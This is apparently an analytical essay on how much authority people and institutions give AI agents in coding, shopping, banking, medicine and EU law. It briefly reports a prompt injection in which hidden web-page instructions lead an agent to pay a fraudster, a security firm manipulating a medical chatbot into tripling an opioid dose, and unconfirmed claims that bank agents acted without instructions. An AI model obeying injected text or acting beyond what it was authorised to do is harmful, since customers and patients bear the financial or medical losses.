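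Meyers also describes a poll of a technology newsletter's readers, in which 72.8% wanted an agent on their work computer to offer suggestions only, and 3.5% would give it broad access but require approval for sensitive actions. Readers chose whether to respond, so the exact figures are unreliable. The most permissive option still required some approvals, so readers who wanted none had no way to say so.

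Data from other companies would help show whether Claude Code's users are typical. Zed, a code editor that works with many agents, recorded 996,800 sessions in the 30 days to 22 June 2026, according to its *Agent Metrics*. Zed's own agent accounted for about 40% of them, Claude for 34%, and OpenAI's Codex for 12%. The sessions averaged nearly eight turns, so people kept coming back to direct the work, but the figures don't include approvals.

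*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises another large set of coding-agent records, in which the median session had three turns and lasted 4.2 minutes. The agent started 87% of the calls to the model, and each user message led to an average of 6.6 calls. These figures show how much an agent does between messages, but a person may have approved every step, so the detailed evidence on approval habits still comes mainly from Anthropic's product.

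Even programmers who turn off every approval prompt usually don't let the agent release software to customers. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that manual checks still control what reaches production, the live version customers use. At Adobe and at Nuro, a self-driving company, agents in auto mode have authority over the commands they run, but they submit finished changes as proposals for engineers to review.

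## Shopping agents: wide use for choosing, little for paying

Many people now ask AI what to buy, but very few let it handle the payment. If an agent buys the wrong television, the shopper has to send it back and wait for a refund, whereas programmers can usually undo what a coding agent does to their files. To encourage people to let AI pay, companies have built checkouts into chatbots and, more recently, given agents access to digital wallets. Most of the evidence on these efforts comes from companies that sell AI, payment services or advice to retailers, so the source of each figure matters.

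### Buying inside ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the US buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Kahn reported in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025) that more than a million merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify would follow "soon". OpenAI had good reason to want this to work, because merchants would pay it a small fee on each sale and many of its 700 million weekly users paid it nothing.

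Someone who asked for hiking boots under $150 would see a few suggestions, press "Buy" next to one, and then confirm the order, shipping and payment details. OpenAI stressed that users had to agree explicitly to each step. ChatGPT therefore never had authority to buy anything, and reached at most level 5 of the ten levels of automation.

By March 2026, OpenAI was moving purchases out of ChatGPT and into retailers' own connected apps, and concentrating on helping people find products, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*. People were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. Walmart sold products both inside ChatGPT and by sending shoppers from it to Walmart's website. One of its executives told WIRED that shoppers were a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they were sent to the website, as Axios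 reports in *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*.

*Stripe releases hundreds of features at Stripe Sessions*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, attributes the rollback to weak consumer interest. That may be right, but it is weak evidence about delegation. ChatGPT made suggestions and the shopper confirmed the purchase on both of Walmart's routes, so reluctance to hand over the decision can't explain the difference between them.

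Walmart's figure suggests that an unfamiliar checkout can by itself cut sales by two-thirds. If so, the same problem may partly explain low sales through real purchasing agents. I would not rely on the exact number.

 

Walmart did not randomly assign shoppers to the two routes, and the products may have differed between them. The company also had a reason to prefer its own site, and was moving its assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT.

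Other explanations have nothing to do with shoppers' attitudes to AI. Few merchants were actively using the ChatGPT checkout, so many shoppers couldn't have bought what they wanted through it. Shopify's president said only about a dozen of its merchants were using AI tools of this kind. Listings were also hard to maintain. Leigh McKenzie of Semrush, a marketing software company, told Search Engine Land that keeping tens of millions of product listings consistent and current is a decade-long problem, and that people fall back on checkouts they trust, such as Apple Pay and Amazon's one-click button. Semrush owns Search Engine Land and sells tools that help companies get found online, so it gains if retailers worry more about being found than about checkout.

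Preference for a familiar shop explains Walmart's result better than a shortage of merchants, which can't explain it because Walmart was selling in both places. Walmart's website already has a regular customer's address, card and past orders.

### What the shopper approves

Meta's Muse, a personal assistant launched in September 2026, goes through the checkout itself. It pays with Link, a digital wallet owned by the payment processor Stripe. According to Stripe's announcement of the partnership, Muse can use the shopper's saved payment method at more than a million businesses that accept Link, and elsewhere Link issues it a single-use card number. Muse is free, and Meta hopes that fees on its purchases will cover the cost of running it.

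Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, describes how an agent makes a purchase. The agent finds the item and creates a "spend request", which gives the amount and explains the purchase in at least 100 characters. The customer approves or declines the request, and Link releases the means of payment only after approval. If shipping or tax pushes the price above the approved amount, the agent has to ask again.

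Some agent purchases on Black Friday exceeded $10,000, and *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) describes shoppers giving "their bots" budgets of that size. But according to Link's help page, a person has to approve the amount of every purchase with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan, as a security requirement. If Link applied this requirement throughout, no large order went through without a person's approval.

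This is somewhat uncertain, because Link's marketing page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, also offers to let people "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". When the wallet launched in April, a person had to review every request, but Hill, the product's manager, wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe planned to let people choose when agents could act without review. Some agents may now be able to do so. Stripe's holiday figures don't separate purchases made under a budget, so the safest conclusion is that people approved the amounts of most, and perhaps all, agent orders.

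Link treats a shopper's approval as covering only the proposed amount, and holds the shopper responsible even if the agent buys something other than what it showed them. A shopper who checks the amount can stop a $900 charge for a $90 pair of boots, but might still receive the wrong size. The agent therefore has a little authority over what it buys, which the shopper may not realise they have given.

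Most of the spending Stripe counts as agents' purchases therefore involved little or no authority to act. It shows how many people let software handle the checkout. Link requires its users to supervise purchases, just as Tesla requires owners to keep watching the road, so their behavior doesn't reveal how much supervision they would choose if it were optional.

### Twenty million dollars

Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. A year earlier, Stripe had processed more than $40 billion in all payments over the same four days. The ratio is

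$20 million / $40 billion = 0.0005, or 0.05%

That is one dollar in 2,000, or 0.05%, but the two amounts come from different years. Stripe's total volume grew by 34% in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Stripe appraises agentic commerce landscape in 2025 annual letter*. If the holiday total also grew by 34% by 2026, it reached about $54 billion, and the agents' share was closer to 0.04%.

The $20 million and the $40 billion also cover different payments. Agents can use Link's single-use cards at shops that don't process payments through Stripe, so part of the $20 million may fall outside Stripe's total. The $40 billion includes payments to software companies, which few people would send a shopping agent to make. Link also doesn't cover every agent. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet using it for agent purchases, as Konrad (2026) reports in *Data: How AI Assistants Are Spending Real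 Money*.

Faisal cites an estimate by Bain, a consultancy, that agents make 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and account for 0.2% of their value, which would make their orders about half the average size. On Stripe, however, agent orders were larger than average. They averaged $248 from Black Friday to the Sunday, while FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion* reports more than 578 million transactions over the 2025 weekend, or about $69 each. Bain and Stripe are probably counting different kinds of purchase, but under either definition agents account for well under 1% of spending.

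At $248 an order, $20 million is about 81,000 orders. At most about 62,000 people placed them, since 31% of the shoppers who used an agent that weekend bought at least twice. In 2025, Visa expected millions of consumers to rely on agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holidays, according to FinTech Global's *Visa pilots prove secure AI-driven payments are ready for mainstream use*. That forecast would come true only if many times more shoppers used other systems than used Link.

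Visa's executives had become more cautious by the autumn. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports that the company was seeing people adopt AI for shopping first. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that agent transactions were still few in late October. Visa earns money when people pay by card, so it has little reason to play down these transactions.

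AI advice already appears to influence far more spending than agents handle themselves. The consultancy Kearney estimates that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales last year (cited in Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). That is about $33 million a day, compared with $5 million a day for agents using Link on the busiest weekend of the year. It is hard to know which of Amazon's sales would have happened anyway, since people who ask an assistant about a product may already be close to buying it.

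### Eighty-fold growth from almost nothing

The level is low, but the growth has been extremely fast. By mid-November, daily agent spending through Link was nearly 80 times what it had been on 1 September, and over the holiday weekend it reached 115 times, according to Stripe figures in FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). From 1 September to 15 November is 75 days, and an 80-fold increase is about 6.3 doublings, so

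doubling time = 75 / 6.3 ≈ 12 days

Agents' spending is not going to keep doubling at that rate. Ten more doublings from $5 million a day would bring it to about the $5.2 billion a day that Stripe processed on average in 2025, and would take only until the end of March 2027. Growth had already slowed by Black Friday. At the earlier rate, spending would have reached 160 times its September level by then, but it peaked at 115 times, even with the sales.

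The multiple is large mainly because spending started so low. Stripe says the holiday peak was equivalent to more than $1 billion a year, or at least $2.7 million a day, and the weekend total works out to $5 million a day. Dividing these daily figures by 115 puts spending on 1 September at roughly $24,000 to $43,000, or about 100 to 200 orders at October's average price of $235.

Muse then launched, with heavy promotion from Meta. Konrad reports that the number of agents using Link also rose from about 70 in September to about 200 by mid-October. A launch like this brings in enthusiasts who had been waiting for the product. Once they have signed up, growth depends on people who weren't waiting, so the early rate is a poor guide to later growth.

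Much of the growth in late November still came from new shoppers. On Black Friday, spending was 95% higher than on the previous Friday, and the number of shoppers was 49% higher. Shoppers placed about 15% more orders each, and the average order was about 14% larger. First-time users made up 41% of the weekend's buyers through agents, though some may have come only for the sales.

Stripe also reports that 56% of people who made one purchase through an agent made a second, and 78% of those who made nine made a tenth. The higher rate may reflect growing trust, or the people who stayed may have been keener from the start, as with Claude Code's heavy users. The 56% may also be too low, because people who first bought in late November had little time to return.

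Landymore quotes two opposing views of this. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's chief economist, called it "a three-month-old technology" and was happy with the growth. Brian Stempeck, whose startup Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, found it "definitely disappointing". Each view suits the speaker's company, since Stripe profits from agents' purchases and Evertune from retailers' interest in AI advice.

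### What shoppers tell surveys

Wahba reports that 54% of US adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. The first figure includes people who tried it once. Less than 1% of retailers' web traffic comes from AI assistants, according to a Bain analysis that Wahba also cites, so AI use is widespread but light, even for choosing. The traffic data don't include all AI advice, though, because a shopper can ask ChatGPT about televisions and then go to a shop.

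The 23% comes from a survey of 2,065 US consumers for Visa, as Bacudo (2026) reports in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*. According to Visa, The Harris Poll conducted it on 26–28 May 2026, so respondents had not yet seen Muse. The answers changed when the question named a payment brand, and 61% said they would trust Visa to manage agents' transactions. Visa benefits from that result, but it is still informative because Visa's name on a payment does not make an agent better at choosing a television. Respondents who changed their answer were probably thinking about fraud and refunds, which belong in L, the user's loss from an error.

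Another Visa survey, described in Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents*, asked US consumers about a series of tasks:

| What the AI would do | Comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Compare prices | 58% |
| Apply discounts | 55% |
| Complete a purchase | 38% |
| Spend money on its own without limits | 27% |

Willingness falls most, by 17 points, between letting AI apply a discount and letting it complete a purchase. It falls only another 11 points when all spending limits are removed, which is surprisingly little given what an agent without limits could do. Some respondents may have read "without limits" loosely, or may tend to say yes to any question about AI. In the same survey, six in ten would not let AI spend any amount without approval.

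Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults surveyed in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable letting an agent complete a purchase and pay by itself, even if they could set spending limits and rules beforehand. Some were happy for an agent to fill a shopping cart unasked, but not to pay for the contents. Their concerns included losing control, errors and liability, distrust of the agent's decisions, and data security. Forrester sells research and advice to the companies building these products, and they have more reason to buy it if the market looks difficult.

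The pattern also appears in Asia-Pacific. Visa's *74% of Asia Pacific Consumers Already Use AI to Shop* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 14,764 people in 14 markets, in which 74% used AI to shop but many hesitated at the checkout. Visa commissioned that survey too, and it sells services meant to reduce that hesitation.

### Is the caution justified?

Shoppers have good reason to check an agent's choices. Visa (2026) gave 22 AI models from 12 developers 15 shopping challenges, such as buying a TV, a laptop or a personal care appliance. The simulated customer left some requirements unstated, so the model had to ask about them, and it was supposed to buy nothing if no suitable product was for sale. The models passed 57.2% of their attempts, with the best passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%.

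*AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents running on Gemini and Muse scored highest. The five most expensive agents averaged 67% and the five cheapest 50%, according to *Visa Finds Shopping Agents Complete Purchases in About 57% of Trials* (EconoTimes, 2026). Many failures occurred because the agent didn't ask an obvious question, such as whether the TV had to work with a games console.

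The 42.8% failure rate may include some good purchases. To rule out lucky guesses, Visa required a model to uncover enough information to justify its decision, so one that bought the right TV without asking questions could still fail. The challenges were also deliberately vague. An agent that reorders the same coffee every month has almost nothing to find out and should do far better.

Even so, the results are bad enough to justify checking expensive purchases. Suppose that returning the wrong TV costs a shopper $50 in time and postage, that reviewing the agent's choice takes $5 of time, and that the review catches 80% of mistakes. At an error rate of 42.8%, the review prevents about $17 in return costs on average. At the best models' rate of 17.8%, it prevents about $7. Even a shopper who places no value on control would benefit from the review unless the error rate fell below 12.5%.

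Reviewing a cart before paying protects shoppers only if they check each item. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor who received 72 eggs that weren't on his shopping list. The agent had added four cartons of 18 to the cart, but he checked out himself. Such a mistake is easy to miss when shoppers check only the total, because the price of a few extra eggs barely changes a grocery bill.

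Who pays for mistakes also matters. Link makes the user responsible for what the agent buys and refers complaints about a wrong choice to the agent's developer, and some banks tell customers that they are responsible for losses caused by their agents. Respondents to Forrester's survey expected the AI company to be responsible. A shopper who learns otherwise has a sensible reason to withhold authority, even if they don't dislike machines.

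Some people enjoy shopping. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director, told the *New York Times* that shopping is "not really a problem to be solved", though someone who markets to shoppers would be expected to think so. For anyone who likes browsing, c in the hand-over rule is zero or negative, because handing over the search takes away a pleasure. This could help explain why so few people use agents. It doesn't explain well why people take advice but make the payment themselves. Most people who enjoy shopping enjoy looking at things, and hardly anybody enjoys typing in a card number, so if pleasure were the main reason, people would do the choosing and let the AI pay.

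Flights, travel and lodging made up over 40% of agent spending through Link in early and mid-November, and electronics drove much of the growth around Black Friday. These purchases are expensive and take a lot of comparing, so an agent saves more effort, and shoppers could still approve the amount before any money left their account. This pattern also fits justified caution better than general distrust of AI or a love of shopping, because people seem willing to use agents for substantial purchases as long as they can stop the payment. But since Link required approval, its data can't show how many shoppers would have let an agent pay without it.

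### Limits in place of approvals

Agent wallets increasingly come with spending limits, which can either authorize an agent to spend up to a set amount or protect against fraud. Link's limits do only the second. They cap what an agent can spend even with the user's approval, and they apply per transaction, per day and over thirty days. Users cannot raise the daily limit.

OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November 2026, lets agents pay within limits the customer sets, as Wahba reports. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has announced wallets in which owners could cap total spending, set a maximum transaction size and restrict agents to approved merchants, according to EconoTimes' *Stripe Lets AI Agents Pay for Software Tools With Link Balances* (2026). If the agent can then pay without asking again, such a limit gives it authority to spend up to a fixed amount. A shopper who allows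 $50 a week for groceries can lose at most $50 a week to the agent's mistakes, and so may accept a higher error rate for groceries than for a television.

The surveys differ on how many people would let AI spend up to a set limit without approval. In Chain Store Age's report, six in ten consumers would not let AI spend anything without approval, so up to four in ten might set a limit. In Forrester's figures, the equivalent share is about a quarter. Usage data from a wallet that offers both approvals and limits would be better evidence, particularly if the company randomly varied which option new customers saw first.

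## Banks, medicine and law: when institutions withhold the authority

A user can set a spending limit within which an agent may pay without asking, but the bank must still accept the payment. In October 2026, several large US banks were blocking AI agents that customers had authorized to use their accounts. Reluctance to give up control therefore can't explain why these customers' agents were unable to act.

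### Agents inside bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major banks were finding unvetted agents operating in customers' accounts. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that customers had often given the agent their username and password. That lets the agent do almost anything the customer can do online. Most banks forbid sharing a login this way, even when the customer agrees, because they require customers to log in themselves. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi also restricted them.

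Some agents had also contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions, according to people familiar with the matter. This claim is hard to assess because the sources are unnamed, a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, and many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. For example, if a customer asks an agent to dispute a charge and the agent phones the bank because the website blocked it, the bank may not know that the customer's request led to the call.

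Most banks allow AI agents read-only access or are moving towards it, as they already do for budgeting apps such as Quicken. Such an agent can find $5,000 sitting idle in a current account and recommend moving it, but the customer has to make the transfer. The bank thus imposes the same division between advice and authority that many users choose for themselves.

Wells Fargo already offered this division for human helpers. Its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that took effect in May, allowed customers to let someone only view an account or also make transactions. Each helper had a separate username, so the bank could see who had acted and end that person's access. It can do neither if an agent logs in as the customer. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* address part of the problem by requiring agents to identify themselves and to answer truthfully if asked whether they are human.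 The bank can still block any agent, and since 27 October its terms for digital services have barred third parties from logging in with customers' credentials, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*.

Banks also have a commercial reason for caution. Colliander notes that agents that search for the best interest rate could raise what banks pay for deposits that are now cheap. If a rival pays 3 percentage points more, a customer with $20,000 gains $600 a year by moving it, mostly at the first bank's expense. Banks are also building their own agents, and Citi's new terms on outside agents don't cover Citi's own.

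Read-only access protects against fraud and also keeps deposits in place, so it doesn't show which motive matters more. A better test would be whether banks let agents move money between a customer's own accounts at different banks. Such transfers carry less fraud risk than paying a stranger, but a bank worried about deposits would want to prevent them. Beliūnas (2026) writes in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that some of the blocking banks are helping to design an official access route for Meta's agent. If that is right, they object more to uncontrolled access than to agents themselves.

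### Who pays for a bad transfer

On 24 November, Wells Fargo added a section on outside AI agents to its terms. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the section, under which transactions that an agent submits are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" and customers use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK". The customer is responsible even if somebody manipulates the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it reads (a "prompt injection"). In its summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo uses milder wording and says requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

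Customers also have to withdraw an agent's permission in good time, keep evidence that they did, and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until the bank has been told. A Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if an agent carries on and the customer can prove that they told it to stop.

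With these terms, Wells Fargo has largely extended an existing rule to software. The May agreement already made customers responsible for all of a human helper's actions, "including those you did not want or intend".

The rule resembles the federal law behind it. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers from unauthorised transfers, defined as those that someone else makes without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. But if the consumer gave someone the card or password, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make them, even if the person takes more than the consumer agreed to. The law firm Goodwin, in its alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), interprets this exception as covering AI agents too.

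| What happens | Likely treatment | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen password, and the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft | Unauthorised | $50 |
| The customer takes longer to tell the bank | Unauthorised | $500, or more if they also leave a bank statement unchallenged for over 60 days |
| A friend who was given the password takes too much | Authorised | Everything taken before the bank is told |
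| An AI agent that was given the password pays the wrong person | Probably authorised | Probably the whole payment |
| A hacker steals the password from the agent's developer | Probably unauthorised | Probably the same as for any other theft |

According to Colliander, no court or regulator has yet ruled on whether an AI agent falls under the exception. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could decide that the agent is only the customer's tool, so the customer made the transfer, or that the customer gave the password to the company that runs the agent. Either way, the customer would probably bear the cost of an honest mistake.

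Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent has been manipulated, because both sides seem to have a reasonable argument. If hidden instructions cause a customer's agent to pay a fraudster, the customer can argue that the fraudster made the transfer without permission. The bank can reply that the agent made the transfer, using a password the customer had given it.

Banks can't settle such questions through their terms alone, because the Act bars consumers from waiving its protections. The terms at Wells Fargo and JPMorgan apply only as far as the law allows. Citi's terms make customers bear the loss even when a hacker breaks into their AI tool, but this may be unenforceable for consumer accounts if the hacker then uses the stolen password directly. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major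 banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

Credit cards come under a separate law, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The cap doesn't help much with an agent's mistakes. If a shopper gives an agent a card to buy a television and it buys the wrong one, the agent had authority to use the card, so the purchase isn't unauthorised. The shopper has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

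If an agent has a customer's bank password, L in the hand-over rule can be the customer's whole balance. This is a good reason to withhold authority, but it probably explains little of people's behaviour so far. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, told Wired that most people don't know what agents are, let alone use them. The small print is therefore unlikely to have deterred them.

### Prescriptions renewed without a doctor

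In medicine, AI can give advice but lacks the authority to act on it, mostly because of licensing. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. None of them could get a prescription from it, however much they trusted it, because only licensed professionals may prescribe.

Utah has made an exception by letting a chatbot renew prescriptions on its own, which no other state had done, according to Constantin (2026) in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

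Doctronic, a health-technology company, makes the chatbot and launched the service in January 2026 at $4 a renewal. A patient in Utah proves their identity, and the system looks up the existing prescription and asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The trial covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions but excludes controlled painkillers, drugs for attention disorders, and injections.

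A doctor has already chosen the drug, so the AI decides only whether the patient can safely keep taking it. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they go to a pharmacy, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. After that, the AI can issue renewals itself and doctors check some of them later, which is level 7.

The initial review is a sensible safeguard against a system that works badly, but it is too small to show that one works very well. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%:

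0.988^250 ≈ 0.05

A system that made a serious error in 1.2% of renewals would have about a 5% chance of making none in the 250 reviewed. At that error rate, it would make about 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The later checks therefore matter more than the first 250, if they cover enough cases.

Doctronic's main accuracy figures come from before the trial. In the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the human clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. These are different tasks from renewing a prescription, and high agreement can be misleading for renewals. If 2% of patients asking for a renewal should be refused, perhaps because they have developed kidney disease, a system that approved everybody would agree with a perfect doctor 98% of the time and still approve every unsafe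 request. The most useful result from Utah would be the share of unsafe requests that the system catches.

Patients may also try to deceive the system. In early 2026, the security firm Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin. This attack would not have worked in the Utah trial because the trial excludes opioids, which is why its list of drugs is an important safeguard.

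Utah's medical board wants the trial of AI prescription renewals halted. Regulators were still allowing the renewals in October, when Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, described them as a way to ease severe shortages of clinicians. Both positions are reasonable. A wrong renewal can injure a patient who could not have noticed the error, but so can running out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. Requiring a doctor is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice if the usual alternative to an AI renewal is a delay.

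### A diagnosis without a clinician's reading

The FDA had already let a machine make one kind of diagnosis by itself. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs.

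Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Of the 819 patients whose results they could fully analyse, 198 had disease serious enough to refer:

| | System referred the patient | System did not refer the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a referral (198) | 173 | 25 |
| Did not need one (621) | 65 | 556 |

The system caught 87% of the patients who needed a referral, missing 25 of 198, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. The design limits the harm from its errors, though 25 missed patients may seem too many for a machine that works alone. Most of the 65 false alarms would lead to an unnecessary visit to a specialist, and a patient whom the system misses should get another test within a year, although a few might lose some sight in the meantime.

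The comparison with a specialist also leaves out people who never see one. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to the AI test during a clinic visit or to a referral for an ordinary eye examination. Everyone in the first group completed the test, but only 22% of the second group had an examination within six months. Even if specialists caught every case they saw, referral would find about 22% of cases in a group like this, while a system that catches 87% and reaches everyone would find about four times as many.

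Adoption was slow even after permission was granted. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 US insurance claims for this kind of AI eye test from 2018 to mid-2023, although more than 35 million people in the country have diabetes. Claims don't capture every test, and for part of that period there was no standard billing code. Still, clinics needed cameras, trained staff and a way to get paid, and the FDA's decision provided none of these.

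### What European law requires

Banks and medical regulators decide case by case which machines may act. The European Union has more general rules. Neither of the two main provisions quite requires keeping "a human in the loop", although people often summarise the rules that way.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of a loan is a standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the outcome. Where a law authorises the decision,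 that law has to provide suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve". Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber argued that its staff reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers accused of fraud, but in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

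Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA only supplied a score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under European law, a score that is formally only advice can therefore count as a decision when the lender always follows it and the outcome affects someone else.

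Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

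| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Significant decisions about a person made solely by automated means | High-risk AI systems |
| Main duty falls on | The organisation making the decision | The developer |
| Requires approval of each decision? | No, if an exception applies | No, except for some biometric identification |
| Starting date | 25 May 2018 | Originally 2 August 2026 for most uses |

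Article 14 requires prior approval only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, a human who can intervene may be enough. A high-risk system could therefore operate at level 6 or 7 and still comply, if its overseers could intervene effectively.

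In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Until lawmakers adopt that proposal, the 2018 wording applies. Britain, which inherited the GDPR, has already loosened its version. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

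These rules mainly protect people from decisions that somebody else has handed to a machine. Those people can't adjust the machine's settings and often don't know that one was involved. The rules have little to do with a traveller who asks an AI agent to book a flight.

### When a required human helps

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can go wrong when an institution removes human checks. From 2015, the government looked for benefit overpayments by averaging people's annual income from tax records across the year and comparing the result with the earnings they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work. Officials used to investigate such discrepancies before demanding money. Without that step, the number of cases rose from about 20,000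 a year to about 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed around A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

The scheme used a crude formula, not AI. An official who looked at a few payslips would have spotted the error at once, but many recipients could not, because they didn't know how the government had calculated the debt. The case is the best argument for requiring a human to check decisions. The rule for handing over decisions assumes that whoever decides whether to check also bears the loss. Here the government saved the cost of checking (c) while benefit recipients bore the loss (L), and an institution in that position will check too little unless someone makes it check.

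Legally required approval can also fail to protect anyone. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process did not use AI, covered common low-cost tests, and took place after patients had received care. Even so, nobody can consider a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures added almost no safety, but they let the insurer attribute each refusal to a doctor.

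Careful review of every case also takes a lot of time, and the testers stopped only 13.6% of a coding agent's dangerous commands, which suggests that such review often fails. Letting people contest a decision afterwards can make better use of reviewers' time. A lender with 100,000 applications a year would need about 8,300 hours to spend five minutes on each. If 5,000 applicants contested the result and each review took half an hour, the total would be 2,500 hours, and the applicants would give reviewers information that the machine lacked. This works only when people know they can object and somebody can still reverse the decision. A late loan is usually better than none, but nobody can reverse a harmful dose of medicine.

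### How a change in liability could release authority

Banks and regulators could withhold authority from AI agents for years while they wait for better evidence. Liability can change much faster, because a company can promise in a single announcement to cover losses.

Suppose an agent pays bills, a wrong payment costs the customer $2,000, and checking each payment takes 50 cents' worth of time and catches half of all errors. The customer values control at 10 cents a payment and believes the agent makes one error in 1,000 payments. Under the hand-over rule, checking is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000 + $0.10 = $1.10 a payment, which is more than it costs, so the customer keeps checking. Now suppose the agent actually makes one error in 10,000. An insurer that has seen millions of payments can cover the full loss for 20 cents a payment, plus perhaps 5 cents for its own costs. Handing over with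 insurance then costs the customer 35 cents a payment, including 10 cents for the loss of control. This is less than the 50 cents a check costs, so the customer hands over, even if they still believe the agent makes one error in 1,000.

The premium also protects people from handing over authority too early. If the agent made one error in 1,000 payments, the insurer would have to charge about $2.05. Checking would then be cheaper for the customer, at $1.50 (50 cents in time and an average of $1 in missed errors).

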